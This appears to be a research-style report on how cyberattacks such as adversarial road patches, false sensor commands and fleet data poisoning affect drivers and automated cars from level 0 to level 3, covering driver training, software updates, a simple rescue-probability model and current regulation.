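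Training also reduced how often drivers checked their mirrors or changed their grip on the wheel. After the siren, trained drivers did so 4.6 times on average, compared with 8.3 times for untrained drivers. After the forced lane changes, the figures were 1.8 and 5.2. Parker, Zhang and colleagues describe the trained drivers as more cautious, but Wang and colleagues infer that they slowed down at once without looking around. Doing so on a busy motorway could cause a rear-end collision.

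The drives came right after the training, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts. It is also a weak test of how drivers respond to new attacks, because one practice question asked what to do if the car changed lanes by itself, as it did in the last drive.

A trial at Old Dominion University compared 3M training with a placebo programme. The placebo matters because any session before a drive might make people more alert. Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, reports that trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily. Unlike the Massachusetts experiment, this trial concerned automated driving, and it covered three types of attack. The published summary does not give the number of participants or the size of the effects. It suggests that the method could transfer to other fields,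 but mentions no later test and no test on an attack type left out of the training.

Practice seems to help with ordinary handovers too. In *Light Virtual Reality systems for the training of conditionally automated vehicle drivers* (2018), people who had practised in a simulator or with a virtual-reality headset responded to takeover requests sooner than people who had read the manual.

Rehearsing attacks could also teach people to distrust equipment that works. In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), 30 pilots faced attacks on three cockpit systems in a flight simulator. Twenty-eight thought such training would be valuable, but some warned that it could lead pilots to ignore their instruments. Drivers may react similarly. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions* reports that people in a level 3 simulator trusted the automation less after turn signals were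 missing, and especially after a ransomware message. Less trust may make a level 2 driver watch the road more closely, but it would be harmful if it led a level 3 driver to dismiss a genuine takeover request as another attack.

Researchers could answer the open questions by training people on one attack and testing them on another some weeks later. A project described in TRB's *Investigating Driver Behavior Under Cyberattacks in Connected Vehicle Environments* is building a standard library of attack scenarios, which should make this easier. Its first tests include a false blind-spot warning and false traffic-light timings.

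### Retraining and updating cars

A car's software usually improves after an attack only if engineers change it. They can collect images of the attack, label them correctly and add them to the data used to retrain the model. They then have to check that the new version has not become worse at ordinary driving. Many cars can install the new version over the internet, through an over-the-air update.

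Before a fix reaches a car, somebody must recognise the attack, engineers must build and test the fix, and the car must download and install it. If the change affects the car's approval, a regulator may also have to agree. The attack experiments discussed so far do not measure how long any of these steps takes. Recognition could take longest, because a driver who corrects a swerve may never report it.

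If 2,000 susceptible cars a day drive over a patch and the fix takes 30 days, 60,000 cars will pass without protection. The carmaker could act sooner by disabling lane centering on that stretch, and a road crew could remove the patch in an afternoon.

A new software version does not necessarily stop an old attack. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested patches made using one driving model on a related model with a different internal structure, and on a version of that second model with extra training. The patches reached 100 per cent on one measure of success and, on another, did about as well as when the attacker knew the exact model. The extra training used a general driving dataset, so a routine update may leave the weakness in place. The result provides little evidence about retraining aimed at the patches themselves.

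By contrast, *Survey on Security Attacks in Connected and Autonomous Vehicular Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which attacks made for one driving model did not work on others. It suggests that models that output a number, such as a steering angle, may differ in this respect from those that sort images into categories. The two models in *Beyond Crash* also used the same type of image-processing network, which may have helped the patches work on both. An attack is probably more likely to keep working after a small update than to work on another carmaker's system.

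Road authorities could also change the signs instead of the cars. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) searched for colours and symbols that software could still recognise with a patch on the sign. People identified 94 per cent of the standard signs correctly, compared with 93 per cent of signs optimised against physical patches and 90 per cent of signs optimised against digital ones. Participants saw a legend first, so drivers might do slightly worse on the road. People would adapt to the new signs easily, but carmakers would have to retrain their models and authorities replace the existing signs.

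### When a whole fleet shares a weakness

One update can protect every car that runs a given model, but one working attack can also threaten all of them. Suppose that 10,000 cars pass a manipulated sign:

| Who reads the sign | Chance of error | Average number of errors | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent drivers | 10% for each driver | 1,000 | Between 900 and 1,100 errors |
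| 10,000 cars with the same model | 10% that the sign fools the model | 1,000 | No errors, or 10,000 |

The average is the same, but only the cars can all fail at once. The example exaggerates this difference. Light, speed and camera position vary from car to car, so even a successful attack would miss some of them.

Drivers' responses are not fully independent either. Ten of the 11 ordinary truck drivers who received no warning made the same choice, and most viewers of the stop-sign video missed the same violation. Differences between drivers protect a fleet only when the quicker or more suspicious ones have enough time to act.

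In the truck study, the protocol worked for all 17 people who received it, but someone had to brief each of them. Software updates don't require this effort for each car. However, a driver who changes cars loses the benefit of the update but keeps what they have learned.

*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) explains that cars sharing what their sensors detect need the same model to combine their data, so a manufacturer or service provider typically trains the model centrally and distributes it to all of them. An attacker who breaks into one car can therefore study the model that all the others use.

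UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025) warns that an attack could compromise hundreds of vehicles at once, and that many people might then refuse to get into an autonomous vehicle again. This is a prediction about a country with 10,000 such vehicles, not a survey result.

### When the attacker adapts

An attacker can buy an updated car and test new patterns in private until one works. The carmaker learns about an attack only if someone notices it being used. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) cautions that trained detectors may have limited ability to catch unanticipated attacks. Updates can still make attacks take more work, because each update may force the attacker to start again.

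An attacker can also interfere with learning by poisoning the training data, which becomes important when cars supply that data. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a fleet that improves its collision detection with data from every car. If an attacker controls a large part of the fleet, the false data can pass as true because so many cars report the same thing.

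*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar risk in federated learning, where each car trains a copy of the model and sends back only the changes. Compromised cars could send changes that make the shared detector miss attacks. The proposed defence discards changes that differ greatly from those of most cars, and records where each change came from. It cannot guarantee protection if the attacker controls more than a certain share of the fleet. It might also discard useful information, since changes from the first few honest cars to meet a new attack would differ from the majority.

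Drivers need feedback to learn, and an attacker can withhold it. In the 2022 simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the false commands stop as soon as the driver engages. A real driver would then find that the car responded normally and might decide that nothing was wrong.

Attackers can also exploit training. All 17 truck drivers trained in the protocol stopped a vehicle whose steering, brakes and engine still worked. That was a reasonable response to a dead instrument panel, but it means an attacker could rely on trained drivers to stop a truck at a particular place. A protocol should therefore leave drivers some judgement about where to stop.

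Teaching drivers to watch the car's path and steer back when it is wrong should work against any malicious patch, as long as they have time to respond, whereas teaching them what a patch looks like would help only until attackers changed its appearance. Nobody has compared the two kinds of training, but some professionals stopped without being warned, which suggests that general habits can carry over to an unfamiliar attack.

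## How the risk changes from unassisted driving to level 3

Drivers can correct a car that drifts off course only while they are looking at the road, and they tend to look less as the car does more of the driving. An attacker also has more functions to interfere with at higher levels. But a highly automated car may have more ways to check its own driving and stop safely, so the risk does not necessarily rise steadily from one level to the next.

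### Four differences between the levels

| Level | What an attacker can influence | How closely the driver watches | Who must detect the failure | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What the driver sees; warnings and emergency braking | Closely, because the driver does all the driving | Driver | The driver obeys a false sign, or the car brakes for nothing |
| 1 | Also steering or speed | Fairly closely, because the driver still does the other | Driver | The car leaves its lane or closes on the vehicle ahead |
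| 2 | Also steering and speed together | It varies, and the driver's hands may be off the wheel | Driver | Either of these, or both at once |
| 3 | Also takeover requests and automated stops | Possibly not at all | Car | The car keeps driving wrongly until the person happens to notice or it crashes |

An intruder in the car's internal network might send false commands at any level, since many level 0 cars also have electric power steering and electronically controlled brakes. A dirty-road patch has no effect on a level 0 car, but at level 1, lane centering alone is enough for the patch to take the car out of its lane in about a second. The risk from the patch therefore increases most between level 0 and level 1.

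The risk at level 1 depends on whether the car automates speed or steering. With adaptive cruise control (ACC), the driver still steers and so has to look at the road, and a false distance reading usually takes several seconds to cause harm. With lane centering alone, the software controls the steering, where errors cause harm fastest. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that a driver's gaze normally guides their hands, and that automated steering breaks this link. It cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers who took over from automatic steering swerved further and came closer to a collision. Under attack, a level 1 car with lane centering may therefore be more like a level 2 car than a level 1 car with ACC.

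### The 2024 level-by-level analysis

Marchiori and colleagues compared human and automated drivers at every level from 1 to 5. They assumed a realistic attacker, who doesn't know the structure of the software or all its training data, can't easily tamper with the sensors, and has to cope with changing weather and traffic. They then used four criteria:

| Criterion | What it covers | Their judgement |
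|---|---|---|
| Ease of attack | The skill and access an attacker needs | Attacks get easier as the car automates more tasks |
| Response time | How fast the driver or car reacts | With an all-knowing attacker, higher levels are more vulnerable; with a realistic one, the car may detect the attack and call the driver |
| Recovery time | How soon normal driving resumes | Higher levels may recover faster |
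| Adaptability | How well the driver or car adjusts and learns | People do better at levels 1 and 2; automation improves from level 3 |

The ranking therefore depends on the criterion. Levels 1 and 2 are harder to attack, while levels 4 and 5 are better at recovery and adaptability. Level 3 falls in between. It gives the attacker more to exploit and adds a difficult handover, but Marchiori and colleagues expect attacks to be crude enough for someone to notice. They don't weigh the criteria against each other, so their analysis gives no overall ranking.

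Much depends on the judgement that attacks stay crude because the software is secret. The tests on production cars support this, since only two of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked. But Marchiori and colleagues also cite a finding that simple changes to an image often work better than attacks computed on a substitute model. If that holds for cars, an attacker may not need to know the software.

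A crude attack is also easier to notice only for someone who is looking, and a level 3 user may not be.

The judgement on recovery is weaker because it assumes that highly automated cars can operate in any environment, which is true only of level 5. Similarly, the judgement on adaptability assumes that cars keep learning from attacks, whereas today's cars mostly improve when engineers update them. Marchiori and colleagues call for a practical testbed to check their criteria.

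### The case for a supervising driver

One argument that levels 1 and 2 are safer under attack than level 3 is that the driver watches the road independently of the car's sensors. False data in the car's camera system doesn't change what the driver sees. At level 3, the same false data can both cause the wrong steering and prevent the takeover request.

There is good evidence that drivers step in without being asked. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* uses an enlarged version of the *ADAS-TO* recordings. The researchers reviewed the videos and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following traffic, leaving out turns, lane changes and stops at junctions. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off.

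Drivers also seemed to react to the kind of approach that a false distance reading in adaptive cruise control would produce. The system was more likely to switch off when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining gap, than a model of human driving predicted.

But the danger often grew for a moment after the driver took over. In 78.5 per cent of the 2,031 cases in which the gap was still closing, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off, and an attacked car has to avoid a collision during that time too.

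Some users describe supervision as hard work. In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (2026)*, one user of Tesla's Full Self-Driving said that watching both the car and the traffic was like having "almost 2 sets of drivers". Another, who had monitored aircraft systems, said they were always watching for the car to make a mistake. These accounts show that attentive supervision is possible, but not how common it is, because people may overestimate their own vigilance.

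### The case against relying on supervision

The opposing view is that level 2 is the weak point, because drivers must stay constantly attentive while their role in controlling the car shrinks, which *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* calls a paradox. A level 2 manufacturer can hold the driver responsible for every missed hazard, whereas a level 3 manufacturer has to plan for a driver who is looking away.

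*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment. At the Technical University of Munich, 45 people each drove a simulated commute five times over 9 to 13 days. The hands-free level 2 car tracked their gaze and warned them if they looked away for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for a total of 10 seconds within 30. They had within reach a tablet with a quiz and videos.

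Near the end of the last drive, the car failed to respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and a construction barrier in its lane, and gave no warning. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.79 seconds between the sign and the barrier. Until then, 22 of the participants had never needed to take over, while the other 23 had received five takeover requests in every drive.

| What drivers did | No earlier requests (22 drivers) | Earlier requests (23 drivers) |
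|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 s of hitting the barrier | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barrier | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who were used to takeover requests trusted the car less and reacted sooner (p = 0.039). This suggests a car that drives very well on ordinary days leaves its driver less prepared for an attack. The result is not conclusive because Nkusi and colleagues recruited the two groups separately and most participants were young men.

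This experiment provides evidence for both sides. All but three drivers avoided the barrier. However, it was large and visible, and they had almost six seconds to avoid it, far longer than the dirty-road patch allows.

The experiment also shows the limits of driver monitoring. Participants spent about 20 per cent of the time looking away from the road, and this share stayed steady across drives, perhaps because of the warnings. If an attack began at a random moment, there would be about a one-in-five chance that the driver was looking away. A driver could look away for two seconds, miss the whole swerve and never trigger a warning.

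### Attention on real roads

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed three groups of drivers, 29 people in all, for four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a level 2 system. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Drivers in one group were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout the month, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers.

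The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports a companion study in which 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles (19,300 km). They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every 5 km, and responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. A driver can nudge the wheel without looking at the road.

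Both studies used small samples and older cars. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, so they may use it on easy stretches where they would pay less attention anyway. A larger project could help separate these effects. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes plans to compare more than 230 drivers with level 2 switched on and with it available but off.

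Hands-free driving may add to the risk. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that drivers using hands-off level 2 look less at the centre of the road and glance less often at safety-critical areas.

In the worst cases, neither the driver nor the automation brakes or steers away. This happened in two crashes in 2024, when Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). One driver was probably distracted by the navigation system, and the other was drunk and using a phone. The cars' monitoring systems also missed glances away from the road.

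Ford said the investigation had found no defect in BlueCruise. These crashes therefore resemble an attack that hides an obstacle, because every part worked but nothing stopped the car. Two crashes can't show how often this happens, and a drunk driver would be dangerous in any car.

Crash statistics also provide little evidence that the supervising driver is an effective safeguard. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, an IIHS vice president says the institute sees no safety benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Front crash prevention, by contrast, has halved front-to-rear collisions. If drivers and level 2 systems reliably caught each other's mistakes, some safety benefit would probably appear in ordinary traffic.

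IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to sharing the steering with the system were more willing to steer in difficult situations than drivers used to a system that switches off when they steer. Designing cars to share the steering could therefore make drivers more likely to intervene when an attack makes the car follow a false lane, even if the car doesn't detect the attack.

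These lapses matter most when an attack is slow enough for an attentive driver to intervene. Even an attentive driver would usually react too late to the dirty-road patch, but with a false acceleration command, the driver's attention could decide the outcome.

### A simple model of rescue

The chance of rescue at levels 2 and 3 can be compared with a small calculation. All the values in it are invented. At level 2, suppose the driver notices the error in 90 per cent of attacks, is then in time in half of those cases, and recovers safely in 90 per cent of the rest:

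level 2 rescue = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.41

At level 3, let d be the chance that the car detects the attack. If it does, suppose the car or the driver makes it safe in 97 per cent of cases. If it doesn't, the person happens to look up and save the car in only 5 per cent:

level 3 rescue = 0.97d + 0.05(1 − d)

With these values, level 3 does better only if d exceeds about 0.39. The chance of rescue is 0.23 if the car detects one attack in five and 0.88 if it detects nine in ten.

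The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Level 2 rescue | d above which level 3 does better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Driver notices only 60% of attacks | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Slow attack, driver in time in 90% of cases | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Fast attack, driver in time in 10% of cases | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Level 3 rescue after detection falls from 0.97 to 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.79 |

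The last row matters most for the design of level 3 cars. A 97 per cent chance of rescue is plausible if the car can keep driving safely without the attacked sensor while it waits for the driver. If it can only sound an alarm and hand over control when it is already leaving its lane, even 50 per cent may be optimistic. The same problem affects the row for fast attacks, where level 3 seems to need almost no detection but the car would have to detect and correct the error within about a second.

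The model leaves out how often attacks work in the first place. The chance that an attempted attack ends in harm is:

chance that the attack works × (1 − chance of rescue)

Suppose an attack works on 60 per cent of level 2 cars but only 10 per cent of level 3 cars, because these have better maps and more sensors. Even if the level 3 car detects only one successful attack in five, 8 per cent of attempts end in harm, compared with 36 per cent at level 2. If the attack also worked on 60 per cent of level 3 cars, level 3 would be worse, with 46 per cent of attempts ending in harm. No one has published a test of the same attack on comparable cars at both levels.

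The value of d isn't fixed either, because an attacker who knows the detector will choose an attack it tends to miss. A level 2 car could have a detector too. Emergency braking with its own unaffected sensor could prevent a crash in either car after a false distance reading, as it did in the simulations by Chen and colleagues. The model also leaves out crash severity and the harm from false alarms.

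### What the rules require in late 2026

In countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations, the requirements differ by level:

| Level | Cybersecurity | Driving function and driver monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | UN Regulation 155 | Separate rules for functions such as emergency braking |
| 1 | UN Regulation 155 | UN Regulation 79 for automated steering |
| 2 | UN Regulation 155 | UN Regulation 171 for newly approved systems; many older ones under Regulation 79 |
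| 3 | UN Regulation 155 | UN Regulation 157 for motorway systems |

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks. For each type of vehicle, the carmaker must assess the risks, take measures against them and test whether those measures work. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. False commands on the car's network clearly fall under that definition, but a patch on the road may not, since the attacker never touches the car's electronics.

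UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which are level 2. Nkusi and colleagues explain that older systems usually checked for hands on the wheel, but the new regulation requires the car to detect when the driver isn't watching, using gaze or, failing that, head posture. It allows hands-free driving as long as the driver is looking at the road. The 5-second limit in the Munich experiment comes from this regulation, and the limit of 10 seconds in 30 comes from Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers. A 0.2-second glance at the road is enough to reset the 5-second warning, so that limit on its own would allow a driver to hardly watch the road.

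The United States regulates level 2 much less. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The NTSB's vice-chair said in March that there were no clear government standards for hands-free systems, so the systems can differ greatly between carmakers, according to Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. Skores reports that no federal rule requires the systems to record data during a crash. The NTSB has recommended stronger rules on both points, but it can't impose them.

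Missing information would also make an attack harder to recognise. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. Nothing suggests an attack, but a car stopped by a phantom obstacle could look the same to outsiders.

China's mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and covers external connections, communications, software updates and data. China restricts hands-free driving at level 2 more strictly than the UN does. In July, its regulators were considering tighter oversight of driver assistance after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, according to The Business Times' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety*.

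### Testing the driver and the car together

None of these rules appears to require testing an unprepared driver in a car under attack. Cybersecurity rules require tests of the car's defences, and driver-assistance rules require tests of how the car drives and whether it detects an inattentive driver. A car could pass both sets of tests even if its driver had no realistic chance of correcting the steering when the car followed a false lane.

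Common test methods tend to leave out the human driver. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that a robot can work the controls when a driver-assistance test needs a driver's input. This makes tests repeatable, but a programmed robot can't show whether a person would notice a drift. The researchers also warn that carmakers could tune their systems to recognise standard test targets without making the systems reliable in real traffic. Newer rules reduce this risk by setting requirements for a wide range of conditions and letting authorities retest cars already on sale.

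Consumer ratings come closer to testing the combination. IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024) rates the features that help drivers use level 2 systems properly, and Euro NCAP scores driver monitoring. But these programmes address misuse and inattention, and an attentive driver can still respond too slowly to an attack.

Researchers could adapt the Munich experiment into a joint test. In the original, ordinary drivers made repeated trips with a monitoring system based on current rules before the car failed without warning. They could replace the barrier with a false lane or a false distance reading, and run the same attack on level 2 and level 3 versions of the car. The results would provide measured values for probabilities that are invented in the model.
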